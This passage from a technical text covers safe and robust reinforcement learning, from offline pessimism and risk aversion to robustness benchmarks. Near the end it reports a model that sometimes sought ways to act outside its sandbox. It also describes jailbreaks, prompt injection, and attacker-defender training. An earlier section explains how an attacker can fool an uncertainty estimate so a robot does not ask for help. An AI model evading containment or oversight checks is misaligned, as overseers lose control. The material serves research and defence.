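The effect is large in practice. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports results on 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, averaged 4.1, while copying the recorded actions averaged 25.1. On data from a half-trained HalfCheetah policy, SAC scored −4.3, worse than acting at random, and copying scored 36.1.

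### Penalising uncertain predictions

MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, trains the policy inside a learned model and lowers the reward wherever the model might be wrong:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The method has four steps:

1. An ensemble of networks learns from the data to predict the next state and reward, each with a mean and a variance.
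2. Starting from recorded states, the policy acts for a few steps in the model.
3. The algorithm subtracts the penalty from each simulated reward.
4. An ordinary RL algorithm updates the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

The justification is that a policy's return in the model differs from its real return by the discounted sum of the one-step errors, measured by how much each changes the expected value of the next state. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as every such error, the penalised return can't exceed the real one. A policy that does well in the penalised model must then do well in reality. Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

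$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big],$$

where $J$ is the real expected return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model. The policy that collected the data should have a small $\epsilon_u$, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy.

The theoretical value of $\lambda$ is too large to use in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is 99. A model whose next-state distribution is off by a total variation distance of 0.01 would then lose 0.99 of reward per step, nearly the maximum of 1. Yu and colleagues therefore tune $\lambda$ and replace the unknown error with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, so the guarantee no longer holds.

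*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement between the models, which measures epistemic uncertainty. MOPO itself penalises the standard deviation that a network predicts, which can be large even for an action whose results are random but well understood. MOPO would therefore still penalise the delivery robot's ramp after a million recorded trips. The difference matters less on D4RL's robots, because their simulated physics contain no randomness and the predicted spread comes mostly from the networks' own errors.

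The penalty raised the average score on the 12 datasets from 23.5 to 36.7, but it didn't help on every dataset. On the Hopper dataset that included expert data, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for the same method without a penalty and 111.9 for copying the recorded actions. MOPO did best when the agent had to go beyond its data. In one test, the recordings showed HalfCheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO earned 4,017, more than twice the best recorded episode, while the methods that stayed close to the recorded actions earned at most 1,070.

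### Halting in unknown regions

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. It trains four models $f_1, \dots, f_4$ and measures their largest disagreement:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\, \|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|$$

If uncertainty is below a threshold, the agent receives the ordinary reward and moves to the state the model predicts. Otherwise, the model sends the agent to a special state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward.

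The delivery robot's five estimates of the chance of a fall differ by up to 0.13. With a threshold of 0.10, the ramp would count as unknown and the robot would never use it, however high its average value. If more data narrowed the estimates to between 0.045 and 0.055, the robot would value the ramp at the full 5.6. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a threshold because it lets the agent take a few uncertain steps if they lead back to familiar states.

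Halting made training more stable, and the return in the model stayed close to the real return, never substantially exceeding it. Without halting, policies often improved for a few hundred updates and then got worse as they learned to exploit errors in the model. MOReL had the best average on 12 of 20 datasets in one comparison with earlier methods.

Simply ending a simulated episode when it reaches unknown regions isn't always pessimistic. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, ends the episode there and gives a reward of 0 from then on. This discourages the agent from entering those regions if it expects positive rewards elsewhere. But if it expects to lose 1.6 by continuing, as on the ramp with $p$ at 0.20, ending the episode becomes attractive.

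On D4RL, Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, but the comparison is unfair because the MOReL scores come from a later version of the benchmark with better data, as Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also raised the average of a MOPO-like method to 65.2 on the older version by tuning the type and weight of the penalty, the number of models and the length of simulated episodes for each dataset. With the same settings for all 12 datasets, which is more realistic, the average was 49.0.

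### Taking the lowest estimate

An agent can also be pessimistic without a model of the dynamics. It trains several Q functions and uses the lowest estimate in the learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s',a')$$

The agent now chooses an untried action only if every ensemble member gives it a high estimate, so one member's chance overestimate is no longer enough. For the delivery robot, the lowest of the five estimates is 1.28, so the robot takes the long route.

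The number of ensemble members sets the degree of pessimism. If estimates of the ramp's value followed a bell curve with mean 5.6 and standard deviation 2.25, the lower of two would average 4.3 and the lowest of three 3.7. The robot would typically take the ramp with two members and avoid it with three. EDAC, which An and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the members respond differently to changes in the action, so a smaller ensemble is pessimistic enough. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists an average score of 76.0 for EDAC on the later version of the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best method listed.

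### Whether penalties track real errors

All these methods depend on $u$ being high where the model is wrong. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on other datasets from the same robot. They also trained policies in the model with no penalty, picked those whose predicted returns were most inflated, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

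| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

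The first three penalties are useful but far from exact. On HalfCheetah they performed worst on policies that exploited the model, which are the most important ones to catch. They also detected large model errors better than distance from the data, which isn't necessarily a fault, since a model's predictions can be accurate in situations missing from its data.

Even a penalty that tracked model error perfectly would not measure danger. A robot may have accurate models of a loading dock, all of which predict that it will fall if it drives over the edge. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) reports an example in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal among 12 obstacles, four of them moving, using distance readings from a laser scanner. Penalising disagreement between the models raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Penalising closeness to obstacles cut it to 1%, and penalising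 the output of a small network trained on past collisions cut it to 14%.

Wang explains that the penalty steers the robot towards predictable places, which can include narrow gaps next to obstacles. The rise from 26% to 34% amounts to 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes, which is borderline evidence. Disagreement was also slightly higher near collisions, so it was a weak warning signal rather than a reversed one. There is stronger evidence that it was much less useful than the alternatives. Wang limits the claim to tasks where the robot can't observe everything and a small step can cause a collision, and accepts that such penalties work better elsewhere.

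### When pessimism costs too much

Pessimism prevents an agent from finding out that an unfamiliar action is better. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays that machine for all 100 rounds, whatever the other one pays. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent with memory to do well on average across an ensemble of plausible models. This agent tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. If ten rounds are enough to tell which is better, it earns on average 3 less than the pessimistic agent when the second machine pays 0.2 per round on average, and 30 more when it pays 0.8.

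Their full method, NEUBAY, applies this idea to simulated robots. It ends a simulated episode when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data, but it subtracts no penalty. To control overestimation, it lets simulated episodes run for hundreds of steps, so that discounting reduces the weight of the agent's guess about the value of the last state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256.

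NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL datasets, close to the best pessimistic methods. Adding a small penalty made no difference on average, and a large one reduced the score to 57.4. The effect of a penalty varied widely between tasks. Heavy penalties significantly reduced scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, but a penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues chose two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this research. Someone who turned to offline learning because tests are dangerous couldn't do that. NEUBAY's advantage over pessimism also depends on trying things out after training, which is harmless with a slot machine but could break a robot on a ramp.

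### Risk aversion

Pessimism responds to what the agent doesn't know, while risk aversion responds to chance. A common measure of risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

$F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the return that the agent falls short of with probability $\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.05$, half of the worst tenth of trips down the ramp are falls and the other half are ordinary successes, so the average is

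$$\frac{0.05 \times (-40) + 0.05 \times 8}{0.10} = -16.$$

The long route always pays 4, so an agent that maximises this measure takes it. The table compares the two kinds of caution.

| What the robot knows about the ramp | Average value | Average minus one standard deviation across models | Worst tenth of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ is exactly 0.05 | 5.6 | 5.6 | −16 |
| Five models put $p$ between 0.01 and 0.14 | 5.6 | 3.35 | −16 |

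More data can lead the pessimistic robot to use the ramp, but it can lead the risk-averse robot to do so only if $p$ turns out to be below 1/120. The worst tenth is the same in both rows because the five models average to a 5% chance of a fall per trip.

CVaR equals the worst-case expected value when an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can raise the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.50, which again gives −16.

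Methods that learn return distributions usually apply CVaR only when choosing actions. Özalp's method instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation caused by chance in the next step, both when learning values and when updating the policy. This is mainly meant to prevent overestimation, but it also makes the agent risk-averse. Özalp argues that a single network can do this with less computation than an ensemble. Both approaches depend on a learned spread, and Prasad found in an audit that such spreads can show risks that don't exist, so a risk-averse agent might give up return without becoming any safer.

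### Changing plans partway through

An agent that measures risk over a whole episode can choose a plan and later rate a different one higher, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose nine in ten of the robot's deliveries are on the ground floor and always give a reward of 8. The rest are upstairs, where the robot must choose between the ramp and the long route.

Before the robot knows its destination, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the upstairs deliveries. These average 5.6 with the ramp and 4 with the long route, so the robot plans to take the ramp. Once it learns that it is going upstairs, it considers the worst tenth of the outcomes that are still possible, which is −16 for the ramp, so it now prefers the long route.

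The ordinary expected return doesn't have this problem, which is why the Bellman equation can work backwards from later states. One remedy is to apply the risk measure separately at every step. This makes the agent's choices consistent, but caution can build up, because planning for the worst tenth of outcomes at each of two steps means planning for a one-in-a-hundred event. The other remedy is to stick to the original plan. The agent then has to remember enough about the episode to follow it, and engineers may find it hard to explain why it takes the ramp when the worst tenth of trips from there averages −16.

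### Slowing down and falling back

A moving robot can often respond to uncertainty by slowing down. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a quadrotor and a remote-controlled car to avoid obstacles. A network predicted the probability of a collision from camera images and other sensor data, and an ensemble with dropout estimated how uncertain that prediction was. The robot had to collide sometimes to learn, but it moved slowly until its predictions became more certain, so its early collisions did little damage.

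Such a rule might limit $(\hat{p} + \sigma)v^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted chance of a collision, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $v$ the speed, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed. If the limit is 0.09, $\hat{p}$ is 0.02 and $\sigma$ is 0.07, the robot may travel at up to 1 metre per second. Once experience has reduced $\sigma$ to 0.0025, it may travel at up to 2 metres per second.

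If slowing down isn't enough, a fallback policy can take over, as SOOPER's cautious policy does when uncertainty pushes the estimated cost over budget. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compared such a takeover with a penalty during offline training. The policy learned nothing useful without a penalty because it overestimated values, and adding one still left it performing poorly in the harder setting. A separate filter that accounted for uncertainty greatly reduced the failure rate, though not to zero. Unlike a penalty, a filter can rule out an uncertain action however large its reward.

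### Asking a person

An agent can also ask for help from someone who knows more. Suppose a person can inspect the ramp and tell the delivery robot which of its five models is right. The robot would then take the ramp under four of them and the long route under the fifth, for an average of 6.14. Without help it can average 5.6 by always taking the ramp, so the answer adds 0.54 a trip. A request that subtracts more than that isn't worth making for one trip, but if the answer stays valid for 100 trips, it adds 54 in total.

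KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, decides when to ask by conformal prediction. It is designed for robots that use a language model to interpret instructions:

1. The language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability.
2. On calibration tasks with known answers, engineers record how much probability the model gave to the right step, and use these records to set a threshold.
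3. On a new task, the robot keeps every step whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If only one step is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and someone tells the robot to take a parcel "to the office" in a building with two offices. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot goes to the first.

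If the engineers set the threshold for 90% coverage and the usual conditions for conformal prediction hold, the options the robot keeps include the right one on at least 90% of tasks. The robot then succeeds at least that often if the person always chooses correctly and the robot carries out the step. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot with a poor language model could meet it by asking almost every time.

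Too many requests for help can overwhelm the people who answer them. If 100 robots each make 40 trips a day and ask twice per trip, people have to answer 8,000 requests. At 30 seconds each, that is about 67 hours of work a day. Busy people may also start approving requests without checking them. Reducing the number of requests requires either accepting more errors or improving the model, so help rates and success rates have to be interpreted together.

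### When there is no safe fallback

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider a mechanism for human intervention mandatory in every real-world application of RL, but they don't think it is enough to make an agent safe. One reason is that help can arrive too late. If a person takes five seconds to respond, a car moving at 30 metres per second has already travelled 150 metres. The agent can't always stop while it waits, because stopping on a motorway is dangerous too and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

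An agent that is uncertain about its current action should compare it with the alternatives before abandoning it, because they may be just as uncertain. Suppose a delivery robot is halfway down a ramp, and its models put the chance of a fall at 2% to 6% if it drives on and 5% to 15% if it brakes. The pessimistic choice is to drive on, because the worst-case estimate is 6% rather than 15%. It would have been better to ask for help at the top of the ramp, where the robot could still wait for an answer. An agent therefore needs to predict its uncertainty far enough ahead to ask while it can still wait safely.

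Offline pessimism provides no fallback of this kind. MOReL's HALT state exists only in the learned model. If rain or a faulty sensor takes the real robot into a region where the models' predictions diverge, the robot still has to act. The policy was not trained to act there, because its simulated episodes halted on reaching such regions.

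## How the methods fare on untrained disturbances and in combination

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own method on the problem it was designed for. This makes the methods hard to compare and leaves open how an agent trained for one kind of disturbance copes with another. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones in a single library. It runs 14 of the robust algorithms and all the standard ones through the same tests, and uses the other three robust algorithms in tests on simulated robots.

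### Scores across 220 settings

Each algorithm trains five times with its own procedure. The researchers then freeze the resulting policies and run each one for 20 episodes in every test setting. To compare tasks, they convert the average return $\bar{R}$ to a score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is a random policy's return (−20) and $R_{\max}$ is an expert's return (3,234), so a return of 1,600 scores about 50. Every task counts equally in the overall average.

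The main comparison has 220 settings, grouped into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. Robust algorithms scored higher than standard ones at every level, but from the mildest level to the most severe, both groups' scores fell and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

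These averages almost entirely measure performance under changed physics. Of the 220 settings, 212 alter a physical quantity such as friction or wind, eight tamper with the agent's actions, and none corrupts its observations. The standard group also includes MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions, so the lead does not come from comparing cautious agents with incautious ones.

Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on. The table compares each type of method with its base algorithm and with the average standard algorithm.

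| Type of method | Gain over base algorithm (95% interval) | Methods with a matching base | Gain over average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the agent learns | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 |
| Online, disturbs the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes how the agent learns | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 |
| Offline, alters the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 |
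| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 |

Methods that generate possible futures have the largest lead over the average standard algorithm, but about three quarters of that lead disappears when they are compared with IQL, the offline algorithm they all build on. The online gains shrink less. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because a fixed dataset may contain little experience of the test disturbances. Two of the rows are based on a single method, and the intervals reflect only the variation between training runs.

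### Intended and actual strengths

A further 44 settings test one disturbance at a time, all on a single robot, Hopper. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is meant to handle does not reliably predict where it does best. Their online results support only the weaker claim that a method can also do best against disturbances it wasn't designed for. DR-SAC, which adds domain randomisation to soft actor-critic, came first against changed physics, which it is designed for, and also against delays. ATLA-SA, the version of ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty, came first against corrupted observations, which it is designed for, and also against altered actions. Among the offline methods, the leader varied by disturbance.

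The last nine settings include combinations of disturbances. The researchers tested ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods, on Hopper and on a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal. Changed physics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delays alone cut Hopper's score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Moving the arm's goal cut the score by a quarter. With all the disturbances together, both methods scored less than half as much as they did without any.

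Some of these conditions were extreme. Damping in the arm's joints, for example, could rise to 1,800 times its normal value, so the arm results don't show how the methods would perform under ordinary wear.

### Keeping training and test disturbances apart

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) distinguish disturbances present during both training and testing from those that appear only after training. They added random noise to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the agent had trained without noise.

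If the delivery robot makes half its practice trips in the rain and then copes well with rain, we still don't know how it will perform on ice. Gu and colleagues tested robust algorithms only with disturbances that were present in training, so their results measure how well the agents learn under those disturbances, not how well they handle new ones.

Choosing the agent that scores best on a test can also inflate its score. If 20 agents are equally good and each one's measured return has a standard error of 0.5, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.9 better than it is, on average. Engineers therefore need one set of disturbances for training, another for choosing between agents, and a third that they use only at the end, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with masses and frictions.

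RobustRLlib only partly separates training conditions from test conditions. DR-SAC trained on the walking robots with gravity, body dimensions and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. That range includes the mildest test settings, so DR-SAC's score at that level partly measures performance on conditions it had practised. The more severe test levels lie outside the range.

### Attacks on safe policies

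A constrained agent gives up some reward to stay within its safety budget, which creates an unusual weakness. Suppose the delivery robot's chance of a fall on the ramp is 0.02 on half of all days and 0.06 on the rest, and the robot can distinguish them with its moisture sensor. The ramp is worth 7.04 on the safer days and 5.12 on the others, and the long route is worth 4. The robot may fall on at most 1% of trips, so it takes the ramp only on the safer days and earns 5.52 on average.

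If an attacker makes every day look safe, the robot always takes the ramp. Its return rises to 6.08, and it falls on 4% of trips. Someone who monitored only the return would think the robot had improved. An ordinary attack, which tries to reduce the return, would make every day look dangerous. The robot would then always take the long route, where its return would be 4 and it would never fall, so a test with that attack would not reveal the risk of falling.

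*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu et al., 2022) found that attacks designed for ordinary agents did not always work on safe ones. An attack that maximised reward was effective, and it was hard to notice because the agent's reward stayed high.

Other disturbances can also make safe policies fail. Gu and colleagues trained two constrained methods on Walker2d with random noise in either the robot's actions or the safety cost it observed. CRPO quickly got worse, while a related method, PCRPO, did better with noise than without. Rahman and colleagues attacked the actions of plain soft actor-critic and six safe RL methods in simulated navigation tasks. All were safe without attacks, but most became much less safe as attacks became more frequent. Deliberately harmful actions did more damage than random ones.

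### Using an adversary to learn what to avoid

Rahman and colleagues' own method, AdvEx-RL, uses its adversary for more than the pessimistic check described earlier. It also trains a safety policy to behave as differently as possible from the adversary:

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{safe}}} \; D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{safe}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The training objective also favours actions with a low expected safety cost, because a policy can differ from a harmful one and still be unsafe. For example, a robot could avoid the edge that the adversary would drive over and go over another one. In use, the policy trained with this objective takes over whenever the check rejects an action.

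Under attack, AdvEx-RL kept a safety score of at least 75%, and Recovery RL came second. The two have similar structures, but Recovery RL learns its safety check from recorded violations, which suggests that AdvEx-RL's adversary finds dangers missing from those recordings. However, the score measures the share of the maximum episode length completed before a violation, so an agent that crashed three quarters of the way through every episode would score 75%.

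The extra protection requires training two policies in addition to the one that performs the task. The adversary also has to break the safety rules as often as it can while it learns, which is acceptable in a simulator but defeats the purpose of safe exploration on a real robot. The attacks altered only actions, so the tests don't show whether the check would work with false observations.

### Robustness and safety together

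SPiDR, one of the methods in RobustRLlib, combines ideas from all three families. It trains a constrained policy under domain randomisation and simulates each next step with several versions of the physics. If the predicted next states differ, it raises the safety cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(s')$$

In the tests, $\kappa$ was 0.075. If different amounts of friction would leave the delivery robot in very different places on the ramp, SPiDR assigns the ramp a safety cost even when no simulated robot falls.

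Chen and colleagues compared SPiDR with four other methods based on PPO. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer without pushing its joints too close to their limits. SPiDR and plain domain randomisation both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under physical conditions outside the training ranges. SPiDR stayed within its safety budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did.

That difference mainly shows the benefit of a cost signal, because the domain randomisation agent had no safety constraint. A fairer comparison would include an ordinary constrained method, such as PPO-Lagrangian, to show how much of the 84% came from the constraint alone.

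In the other task, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid had to walk. The two policies with the highest scores under changed physics stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions. SPiDR had the highest return and survival rate under those delays. The delays ranged from 20 to 80 milliseconds, but training for some methods included delays of up to 60, so this was only partly a test of new conditions.

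All five methods trained for the same number of main steps, about 147 million for the humanoid and 157 million for the drawer. SPiDR also simulated eight auxiliary copies of each environment, and the count appears to leave out those steps.

### A robot controlled from camera images

Chen and colleagues also tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest disturbances they measured, it kept 95% of its undisturbed performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred.

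A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but had almost no effect. As in Korkmaz's tests on Atari games, the size of a change to an image poorly predicted the harm it did. The researchers measured how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ended up in the mouse. They also did not test any robust training method on this task, so the result does not show how to fix the weakness.

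### Ensembles inside adversarial training

An adversary that keeps learning keeps changing the problem that the agent faces, which makes the agent's value estimates unstable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, address this by training the agent with an ensemble of Q functions, or critics. They combine the critics' estimates as

$$Q_E(s,a) = \mu_Q(s,a) + \beta(n)\,\sigma_Q(s,a), \qquad \beta(n) = \beta_0 e^{-\lambda n/N} + \beta_{\min},$$

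where $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation across the critics, and $n$ counts the training rounds out of a total of $N$. The bonus for uncertainty is large at first and soon becomes very small. With the delivery robot's five models, the ramp would score 7.85 at the start and about 5.6 by the end.

The agent can be optimistic during robust training because it learns in a simulator, where it can correct its mistakes. Three pessimistic versions did worse on all four tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversary already makes good actions hard to find, and that pessimism leads the agent to reject even more of them.

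For the final test, they froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table compares UACER with RARL and QARL. QARL, which UACER builds on, is a version of RARL that gradually makes the adversary more rational. Each entry gives the mean return over five training runs and its reported spread.

| Method | Cartpole swing-up | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
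| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

The gains on Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop are clear, but on Cheetah-Run the difference from QARL is smaller than its standard error. On Cartpole, where rewards are rare, the spread of QARL's scores is larger than their mean, which suggests that some runs never learned the task. Two other adversarial methods scored zero there. Much of UACER's advantage on Cartpole may therefore come from learning to balance the pole at all, and less from resisting attacks.

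Removing the ensemble, the uncertainty bonus or the measures that keep the critics different from each other reduced performance. On Hopper-Hop, performance peaked at five critics and then declined. Soft actor-critic normally has two critics, so using five means 2.5 times as many critic updates for both the agent and the adversary. Wu and colleagues argue that parallel processing prevents a large increase in training time, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

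Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than it appears. It assumes that the critics are independent and unbiased, although they all learn from the same target. The paper states that the expected error of the combined estimate shrinks almost to zero during training. For a fixed number of critics, the assumptions support this claim only for the bias. The average of five independent estimates, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, would still have a standard error of about $0.45\sigma$.

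RORL uses an ensemble of ten critics as a defence in offline learning. It smooths the policy and the critics around each recorded state, and lowers the values of slightly altered states where the critics disagree. It was the strongest offline method in RobustRLlib, but on the walking tasks it had three million training updates, while most of the other offline methods had one million.

### Fooling an uncertainty estimate

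RORL, UACER and SPiDR use uncertainty only during training, so an attacker who arrives later has no estimate to manipulate. An agent that uses uncertainty to decide when to stop or ask for help is more exposed. Its estimate depends on the same observations as its actions, and an attacker who knows the ensemble can reduce the disagreement with a gradient attack:

$$\hat{s} = s - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\, \sigma(s,a)\big)$$

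Suppose the delivery robot asks for help when the standard deviation of its models' estimates of the ramp's value exceeds 1. On an icy ramp, the standard deviation is 2.25, so the robot asks for help. If an attacker replaces the sensor reading with one from a dry day, the standard deviation drops to 0.24 and the robot drives onto the ice without asking. The attacker could also make dry days look unfamiliar, so that the robot asks for help on every trip.

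Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because observations chosen by an attacker are not exchangeable with the calibration data. A detector that compares each new state with the one predicted from the previous state and action would be harder to deceive, since the false readings would have to be consistent over time. These conclusions follow from how the estimates are calculated, and experiments would be needed to establish how large an attack must be. The tests in RobustRLlib don't measure this, because its gradient attack on observations is designed to change the agent's action, not its uncertainty.

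### How to read robustness results

The number of training runs matters more than the number of test episodes. Five policies tested for 20 episodes each provide 100 episodes but only five independent examples of what the training method produces. Five runs can leave wide confidence intervals, as the CRAX tests showed, so a small lead may be due to chance.

A result also depends on how hard the testers tried to make the agent fail. Gu and colleagues had a language model choose false observations for PPO on Ant, which reduced its return more than random noise from the same range. The defended Go programs looked secure until researchers trained new adversaries against them. Wu and colleagues' final test meets this standard, although a stronger adversary might still do more damage. The gradient attack in RobustRLlib does not plan ahead and works only on networks without memory. ATLA-SA uses a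 network with memory on Hopper, so the attack can't be used on it there, and its lead on corrupted observations may come mainly from tests with random noise.

A fair comparison requires similar tuning and training for each method. In RobustRLlib, ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps and PPO for two million, as in the original ATLA experiments. Some of the gain of ATLA and ATLA-SA over PPO may therefore come from longer training. RobustRLlib evaluated most methods using their final policy, but it used the best checkpoint for RFQI, a robust offline method. Equal numbers of steps also don't guarantee equal computation. On Walker2d, two million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while one million steps of soft actor-critic took 1.6 hours.

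A ranking from a simulator may not hold on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues used logs from a real robot to check their disturbance levels for the battery task. The real delay was 83 milliseconds and the command error was 0.02 radians, both at the second of the four levels. The tests therefore covered realistic delays and command errors, but the policy ran only in simulation.

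## Language model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of writing. They then use reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. A language model agent can also use tools, for example to run code or open web pages.

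### States, actions and rewards

The state is all the text so far, including the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. The action is the next token or, if we use larger steps, a whole answer or tool call. There are too many states to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens. When the model is only writing, it adds each new token to the end of the text. When it uses a tool, the next state depends on how a program or website responds.

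The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements. People compare two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same request $x$, and the network learns scores $r$ that predict their choices:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. The language model then learns to maximise

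$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The second term discourages it from drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

For tasks with checkable results, an automatic grader can replace the reward model. It might compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on a program. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) combines such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that does without a value function. GRPO samples several answers to the same request and compares each reward with the group's average:

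$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

The model explores by picking tokens partly at random, which makes its attempts differ. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts includes a success in only about 8% of cases. Developers therefore run a very large number of attempts, and when the model has tools, each attempt can have effects beyond the text it produces. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed computing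 environment meant to contain it.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that the model answers it. Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. Prompt injection resembles an attack on a robot's observations, but without a perturbation budget. The hidden text can have any length and wording, so there is no set $B(s)$ over which to smooth the policy or certify its actions.

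Joint training, which resembles RARL, repeats four steps:

1. An attacking model writes a disguised request, or a text to hide in a page or file.
2. The defending model responds without knowing whether it faces an attack.
3. A judge, usually another model, scores whether the response was harmful and whether it completed any legitimate task.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker to cause more harm and the defender to cause less.

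A defender could win this game by refusing every request, so training also needs to include ordinary requests and reward the defender for answering them well.

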